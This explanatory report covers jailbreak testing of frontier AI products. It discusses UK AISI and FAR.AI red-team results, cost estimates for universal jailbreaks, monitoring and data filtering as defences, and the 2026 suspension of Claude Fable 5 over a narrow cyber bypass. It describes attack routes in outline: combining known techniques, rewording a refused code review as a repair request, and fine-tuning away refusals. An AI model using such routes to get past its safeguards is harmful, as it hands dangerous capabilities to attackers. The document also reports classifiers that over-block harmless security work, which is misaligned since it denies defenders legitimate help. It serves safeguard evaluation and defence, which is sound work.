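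OpenAI similarly reproduces, fixes and re-tests reported jailbreaks. It also keeps searching for new ones automatically after release, and has a team on call around the clock to deal with findings about Astra.

Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to report an attack instead of using or publishing it. Anthropic raised its maximum payment to $35,000 in the later tests and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on more questions. It also gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which improved their reports.

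These programmes can reveal faults unrelated to how well a classifier recognises harm. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

Patching can't take back an answer that an attacker has already saved, and it can't fix an attack that nobody reports or notices. A narrow patch may also stop one version of an attack and leave close variations working, as the UK AI Security Institute found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

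Monitoring across many requests can help developers notice attacks without waiting for a report. An attacker looking for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and the failures form a pattern even if each one looks innocent.

Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 users who send 100 each, and the developer reviews any account with at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, an honest user has about a 0.015% chance of reaching three flags, so the developer would review about 15 honest accounts. An attacker who sends 100 requests, each with a 10% chance of being flagged, would reach three flags 99.8% of the time.

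In practice, false alarms aren't independent, so a working chemist might be wrongly flagged three times in a morning. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts. Even so, a classifier that stops nine attempts in ten would be easy to beat if attackers could keep trying, but much harder if the developer monitors attempts and bans attackers after a few failures. Monitoring can also reveal a forbidden task that someone has split into permitted parts.

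### Open-weight models and filtered training data

None of these outer safeguards protects an open-weight model once its developer has released it. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but anyone who wants harmful answers can run the model without it. The developer can't see the conversations, ban the user or patch copies already downloaded. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it with a little fine-tuning or by erasing the refusal direction.

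Developers of open-weight models can instead filter the data before pretraining to remove documents on hazardous subjects, such as how to make pathogens more dangerous. If the model has never learned the information, a jailbreak can't extract it. Even if someone removes all the refusals, the model will comply but give vague or wrong answers on those subjects.

An attacker can still try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the missing documents. This is harder than removing refusals, because the attacker has to find the right material and may need some of the expertise that the model was supposed to provide. The attacker can also get around the filter by putting the documents in a prompt or connecting the model to a search engine, since the model can still read and reason about text that was missing from its training.

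Filtering works best when the danger lies in specific facts that few harmless tasks require. It is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has most of the skills needed to exploit them. Even in biology, a broad filter would remove material that students and medical researchers need.

The filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who misses something may have to train the model again. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which would take much less compute than retraining. But Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields where researchers regularly break published defences.

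An ordinary jailbreak test can miss the benefit of filtering, because a filtered model may comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer. Testers need to remove the model's refusals first, then measure how much help it can give and how much further training it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

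## Expert attempts to break the best-defended systems

Someone attacking a commercial product has to get past all of its safeguards, not just the model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the safeguards of many such products, often with the developer's help. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

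UK AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. It says the forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The testers could use a different jailbreak on each system, so a single input may not break them all.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's main example of progress compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second system required a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours of expert work, or about 40 times as long by the institute's figure. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

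A comparison of two systems is weak evidence of a trend, and UK AISI doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same company. Xander Davies of UK AISI, who gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, called the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric". That time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. It may also understate the improvement in defences, because Davies's team, by his account, developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences got better. Testers using only the methods available six months earlier might have needed more than seven hours.

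Davies reported differences nearly as large between topics on a single model. His team took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break it on other harmful requests. Breaking recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. UK AISI attributes these gaps mainly to how much companies invest in defending each product and topic. It adds that a topic with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying legitimate users.

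More capable models were not much harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31), and Davies described the trend as slightly positive.

The comparison shows that a GPQA score poorly predicts whether a model will resist attack. It can't isolate the effect of greater capability, because the models' developers put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

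### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks in two OpenAI systems released in 2026. AISI's experts took six hours to develop one for cyber requests to GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

UK AISI then tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds (OpenAI doesn't say how many). After each round, OpenAI changed the system in response to the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model about as capable as before on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

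The testers had far more information than an ordinary user. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for safety, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had given UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and had switched off some protections so that the testers could attack parts of the system separately.

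Someone outside the company usually learns only that a request failed, not which layer stopped it or how close it came to getting through. An outsider as skilled as UK AISI's testers would therefore probably need longer than they did. But developers have good reason to give testers this access, because it lets testers find weaknesses before attackers with more time do.

Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They had similar inside information and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. It also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported.

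OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single harmful answers because a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker had to find a new jailbreak for each exchange, OpenAI argues, the cost would rise exponentially. Suppose each exchange gets through with probability 0.95 and one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of completing 100 exchanges is then:

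0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

OpenAI's argument is weaker if the attacker can retry a failed exchange. Even if half of all tries failed, 100 exchanges would take about 200 tries on average, so the number of tries would grow in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI's monitoring catching people who keep retrying. It also gives little reassurance about the jailbreaks that UK AISI found, since some of those kept working throughout a long task.

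Cyber was also the weaker of the two areas OpenAI's monitors cover. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. Malicious cyber requests are probably harder to pick out because OpenAI lets ordinary users do a lot of security work that could serve attack or defence, such as looking for flaws in code.

In February 2026, UK AISI researchers published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for two leading classifier systems but triggered many flags while doing so.

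### FAR.AI's test of four companies' products

UK AISI's times are hard to compare across companies because its testers adapt to each system. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on products from four companies. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026, and three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, in the week of 13 July.

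Of the 360 harmful requests, half in each domain asked for technical information that would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave. The other half were less technical but openly stated a harmful aim. Two outside experts rated each technical request. They agreed less on requests about chemistry and explosives, where the information more often has legitimate uses.

The attacks combined 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm and colleagues changed the wording because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate in public. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 that seemed likely to work.

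Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on another 24 in that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72. An attack that the graders judged successful 75% of the time would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time, so the screening probably discarded few universal jailbreaks.

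The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain.

| Product | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated) |

An expert-chosen attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did this without adapting to either product, mostly by combining a few effective techniques and leaving out those that rarely help. Random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

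Some techniques raised the success rate on both products in most domains, while others helped only in some cases. The techniques that worked on both products are further evidence that the idea behind an attack can transfer between companies' models.

### Where the protection came from

Biology was an exception even on the two weaker products. In the team's cost estimates, neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro has a universal jailbreak in biology. Among the expert-chosen attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, although Grok 4.5 had a similar number to Grok 4.3, or more, in the other domains.

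A control test by Timm and colleagues suggests why. When they sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's interface rejected 97% to 100% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but no more than 3% of the requests in any other domain. Grok's interface rejected 81% to 83% of the biology requests. Both companies seem to have put a biology filter in front of the model and not fully extended it to other subjects.

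Fable 5's interface rejected every plain request in all five domains, so those requests never reached the model. The null result for Fable 5 is therefore strong evidence about the product but weak evidence about the model's refusal training. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because its interface rejected at most 3% of the plain chemical requests, yet no attack was universal in chemistry. The model's own refusals, checks on its output, or both may have been responsible.

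When asked to classify the 360 plain requests, Gemini labelled or blocked all of them as harmful, and Grok 4.5 did so for all but one, so a failure to recognise harmful requests doesn't explain their weaknesses. When the team made each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* goes further than these results when it says that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

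### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The $58 and $278 are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on random attacks against each product by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies totals of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages leave out the cost of building the toolkit and the time of the people running it.

An average of this kind can be misleading if many of the jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea. The team therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one, using a formula that comes down to:

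expected cost = price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose each request costs $0.05, an attacker sends an average of ten requests to test each attack, one attack in 100 is universal, and no attacks are near-duplicates. The expected cost of finding a universal attack is then $0.05 × 10 × 100 = $50.

In the team's version, the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Attacks that survive face about 100 more requests, because it takes 103 in all to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 75% and one of 85%. The estimates are:

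| Product | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

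Grok 4.5's weakest domain differs between the two methods. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as the cheapest to break, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but in these estimates it is the most expensive of the four domains where any attack worked. This may be because the cyber jailbreaks were especially similar to one another or barely passed the threshold, since the formula gives less weight to both kinds. Both methods rank the four products in the same order.

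The formula divides by the number of successful attacks, so it can't be used when no attack worked. In that case, Timm and colleagues replaced the zero with 3.0, the largest average number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. With 1,000 attacks, this means assuming that one attack in about 334 works, and the $14,200 is the cost of trying that many.

The figure is rougher than it looks. It is the same for every empty cell in the table, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The formula uses each model's own price per request, so the floors should differ, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why they are identical.

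They also write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but their calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, not on what a particular attacker would pay. If one attack in 334 worked, about 63% of attackers would find a working attack within 334 tries.

The floor also applies only if the attacker keeps drawing from the same pool of fixed attacks. If a specialist charging $200 an hour could break a product in six hours, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, the labour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 floor. UK AISI had inside information, but the comparison shows that $14,200 is the price of only one way of searching for a jailbreak.

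Attackers can also choose the cheapest product that is good enough for their purpose. FAR.AI concludes that the security of all frontier models depends on the weakest one, which is right if the weakest model can give the same help. The study didn't measure whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help, so it can't show that Grok 4.5's answers were as useful as Fable 5's would have been. UK AISI argues for defending the most capable systems first, because good safeguards give everyone else time to prepare before other developers match those systems' capabilities more cheaply.

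### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a random attack has probability p of being universal on a product, and tries are independent. The chance that 1,000 tries find nothing is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.003. So if a test finds nothing in 1,000 tries, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of random attacks work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. Lower rates are entirely consistent with the result:

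| Share of attacks that are universal | Chance of finding none in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

FAR.AI drew its attacks from over 100 million combinations, so even a 0.3% success rate could mean over 300,000 jailbreaks.

The limit also assumes that the test would have detected any universal jailbreak it tried. If grading errors caused it to miss half of them, the limit would double to 0.6%. Timm and colleagues couldn't check how often their graders missed harmful answers from the best-defended models, because none of the 200 answers they labelled by hand, 100 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, was a real jailbreak.

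The same calculation gives a limit of 0.6% for the 500 expert-chosen attacks, but one person chose them deliberately, so they aren't independent random draws. At best, the limit applies to further attacks that person would choose in the same way.

None of these limits is much use for predicting how well an attacker who learns from failure would do. For example, a lock with ten switches, each either up or down, has 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting opens it, someone who tries settings at random has about a 38% chance of still being locked out after 1,000 tries. If the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the same person can set the switches one at a time and open it in about ten tries. In both cases, just under 0.1% of the settings work.

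Attackers get some feedback from real products, but it isn't very clear. They learn more from a partial answer than from a flat refusal. UK AISI's testers got much clearer feedback because they could see how the classifiers labelled each message.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because each one needs its own search, which would have been impractical to repeat for so many attacks and requests. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the leaderboard as deliberately easier than the hardest possible test for this reason.

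A null result of this kind can rule out little. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, with either random or expert-chosen attacks, even though UK AISI had developed one for cyber in six hours. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test, but FAR.AI's method does not measure how quickly a skilled team could find another.

### Why UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol and FAR.AI did not

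The two organisations reached opposite results on GPT-5.6 Sol within a few weeks of each other, but their tests differed in almost every respect:

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | The interface sold to customers |
| Skill | Specialists developing jailbreaks for this system | Random combinations, plus attacks one specialist chose in advance |
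| Domain | Universal jailbreaks reported in cyber, including long tasks with many steps | Five domains, with written answers only |
| Threshold | No percentage published | At least 75% of a domain's 72 requests |
| Budget | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often taking hours | 1,500 fixed attacks |
| Safeguards tested | Versions before launch, changed between rounds | The public version in the week of 13 July 2026 |

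The domain alone can't explain the difference, because FAR.AI tested cyber too. But FAR.AI tested only whether the model would write a harmful answer, whereas UK AISI also had the model carry out long tasks. Many individual steps in a long task look like ordinary programming, which may make them harder for a monitor to judge.

FAR.AI's threshold could have excluded some successful attacks. An attack that worked on 60% of its cyber requests would not have counted as universal. We can't tell whether UK AISI's jailbreaks would have passed this threshold, because OpenAI's account doesn't give their success rates. OpenAI set a looser standard for its private testers, at least initially. They had to get forbidden output on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then tried the attack on longer tests.

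Timing probably also mattered. FAR.AI tested Sol just after OpenAI had spent weeks fixing the jailbreaks that UK AISI and the four private teams had found, so any attacks in FAR.AI's collection that resembled those would have been less likely to work. But UK AISI had found new jailbreaks after each earlier set of fixes, so the launch version very likely still had some.

The most important difference is probably that UK AISI could adapt its attacks using detailed feedback, while FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defences, adaptive attacks likewise beat many defences that had stopped fixed attacks. To separate the effects of feedback and inside information, UK AISI's testers could attack the public version of Sol with only customer access. If they still succeeded within hours, OpenAI's safeguards would be weaker than the FAR.AI result suggests,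 but if they needed weeks, much of UK AISI's earlier speed must have come from its special access.

The results are compatible. FAR.AI showed that a moderately careful attacker with a large collection of known techniques would probably fail against Sol but would succeed cheaply against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. UK AISI showed that well-informed experts could still break Sol.

### Claude Fable 5

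Claude Fable 5 may be an exception to UK AISI's finding that every system has a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, after other researchers reported a narrow bypass, Anthropic repeated that no universal jailbreak was known "at the time of writing".

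If these testers were as good as the experts who broke an earlier system in seven hours, this is strong evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break. Suppose a universal jailbreak took seven hours to find on average, with success equally likely in any hour. The chance of finding none in just 100 hours would be:

e^(−100/7) ≈ 0.00006%

The calculation is crude, because people who have run out of ideas may learn little from another hour of trying. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the time came from UK AISI or others with comparable skill. But the calculation would have to be very far off for Fable 5 to be a system that can be broken in seven hours.

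The evidence that no universal jailbreak exists is weaker. Anthropic doesn't claim this, and writes that it hopes to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do. It also had an incentive to present the safeguards as strong while the US government was restricting the model, although it reports that US government testers agreed. FAR.AI's later null result is useful because it came from outside the company, but it covers only fixed attacks.

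Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, leaving a wider margin of safety than in any earlier launch. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The wider margin means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material that they block as a precaution. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were of this minor kind.

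Anthropic later relaxed some of these safeguards. Since a change on 7 August, the system has handed about 85% fewer biology conversations to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The drop could come from a more precise classifier, which need not help attackers, or from less caution, which might make jailbreaks easier. FAR.AI's biology results predate the change, so they don't show how the newer safeguards would perform.

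Members of the public have also claimed to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim made shortly after the launch, and another, made on 24 July 2026, is unverified. A screenshot of one harmful answer would not show that a jailbreak is universal. Someone independent would have to run it on many requests that its inventor hadn't seen and check that the answers were useful. They would also have to confirm that the answers came from Fable 5, because the system can pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8.

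### Newer models

FAR.AI's July results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's published tests of Astra's robustness don't show how many hours or dollars it takes to break the model, so we can't place it on UK AISI's scale or FAR.AI's. UK AISI's September 2026 study of Astra was about unauthorised attacks the model carried out in simulations, not about users getting past its safeguards.

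## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before its release. Three days after release, the US government restricted the model because of a much narrower bypass, and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer until July. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and had no agreed way to measure it.

### From release to return

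Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block the use of the model's most dangerous cyber abilities.

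Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite those safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Decoder reported that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem.

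On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the company received an export control order covering every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that checked the model every minute and recorded losing access at 9:59 pm.

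The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

### The government's reasons

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that the stated concern was use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

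An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this legal power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules don't cover remote access.

Officials gave reporters more detail, mostly anonymously. They maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The NSA believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). A US official said the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

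If the NSA meant that it could remove the guardrails in general, its finding was far more serious than the bypass Anthropic describes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a complete failure of the safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos 5. But without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA found anything beyond the Amazon technique. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

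The two sides also gave different accounts of the negotiations. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

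One official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. That is true, and Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully robust. But the complaint also applies to Anthropic's competitors, since expert testers have broken nearly every system they have tried. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release.

Some critics suspected that past disputes with Anthropic had motivated the government. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the controls. Sacks denied any connection with the disputes.

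### What the bypass produced

The most detailed independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic asked her to review the Amazon report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

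According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris calls this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders and says it was not a bypass.

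Anthropic accepts that it was a bypass, but considers it borderline. In its account of 30 June, the company adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

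These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, which Kahn (2026) describes in *'Fix this code'*. But Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about what the researchers found.

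The comparisons don't show whether the same kind of request would get more dangerous help with harder code. Weaker models could find the flaws described in the report, and some of those flaws were already public. The bypass would matter much more if a request for repairs also led Fable 5 to find flaws that only the strongest model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code.

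### When repair and attack need the same answer

Suppose a program stores ten names and displays the one at whatever position a user asks for, without checking that the position exists. A user who asks for position 11 may see data that should be private. A defender has to notice the missing check to repair the program, then ask for position 11 to confirm that the program now rejects it. An attacker needs the same information, and the defender's test is also a small demonstration of the attack.

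A real attack usually takes further steps, such as getting from one exposed piece of data to control of the computer. A developer can refuse help with those steps and still allow repairs. In its account of the safeguards, published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories along these lines:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
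| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | blocked |
| High-risk dual use | developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | blocked until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | many allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | allowed, apart from false alarms |

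Most of what Moussouris describes falls into the two lower categories. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation, but weaker models could produce the same exploit.

The boundary between high and low risk depends on what other companies' models can do. A classifier can't determine from a request and its answer whether a competitor's model would have found the same flaw. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5's answers stay the same.

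Fable 5's safeguards apparently responded more to how a request described the work than to what the answer would reveal. Requests are easy to reword, so such safeguards are a weak way to withhold information. But if the safeguards blocked every answer that revealed a flaw, they would also block most security repairs. Moussouris concludes that Anthropic can't remove the ability to reveal flaws without making the model worse for defence. Her argument is convincing for ordinary flaws, but less so for flaws that only the strongest models can find, because attackers have no easy substitute for those models.

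### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. This margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request and also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for how dangerous they look, and harmful requests normally score above 60. Without a margin, the developer would block scores above 60. With a margin, it might block everything above 40. Now suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 15:

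| Request | Normal score | Score with jailbreak | Blocking above 60 | Blocking above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine security repair | 50 | 35 | allowed with or without the jailbreak | jailbreak gets it through |
| Building an exploit | 70 | 55 | jailbreak gets it through | still blocked |

With the margin, someone could truthfully report a successful jailbreak even though the system still refused to build the exploit. A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by 35 would defeat both limits. The margin therefore helps most against small bypasses, but it also creates more opportunities to find them because it makes the system refuse more harmless work. The number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of a system with a wide margin.

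After the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not new variations on it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that organisations without access to Mythos 5 will suffer most.

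The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it, so the new classifier withholds little from an attacker who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests. The classifier could make a difference for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, but defenders would also lose Fable 5's help with those flaws.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

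- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the initial level. Assessors can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, for instance because the developer can't fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

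Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

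Attacks on Claude Opus 4 had already shown that a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task. Four Anthropic researchers measured this loss using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when using maximum reasoning. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under an automated universal attack.

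How much a jailbreak degrades a model can determine whether an attacker gains any capability from it. Suppose a model normally solves 90% of a set of tasks, and the best freely available tool solves 70%. If a jailbreak reduces the model's ability by 33.1%, the model solves about 60%, and the attacker would do better with the free tool. If the reduction is only 7.7%, the model still solves about 83%, well above the free tool. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making frontier models much less capable.

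Their results are less certain to apply to cyberattacks, because the tests used multiple-choice questions about biology. Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, they cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol that worked throughout long cyber tasks with little apparent loss of ability. The Amazon technique used a plain, undisguised request, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to reduce Fable 5's performance.

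### Rating the Amazon report and a universal attack

The table applies the four criteria to the Amazon report and to an imaginary universal attack on Fable 5.

| Criterion | Amazon report | Imaginary universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | zero, if other models can do everything the report showed | high, if the model keeps its strongest cyber abilities |
| Breadth | above zero, because it worked on several flaws | high, because it works on many kinds of offensive task |
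| Ease of weaponisation | mixed, because the request was simple but the test scripts took manual work | high if one prompt is enough, low if it takes skill and many retries |
| Discoverability | high, because the press has described the technique | zero if a trusted tester keeps it secret, full once it is public |

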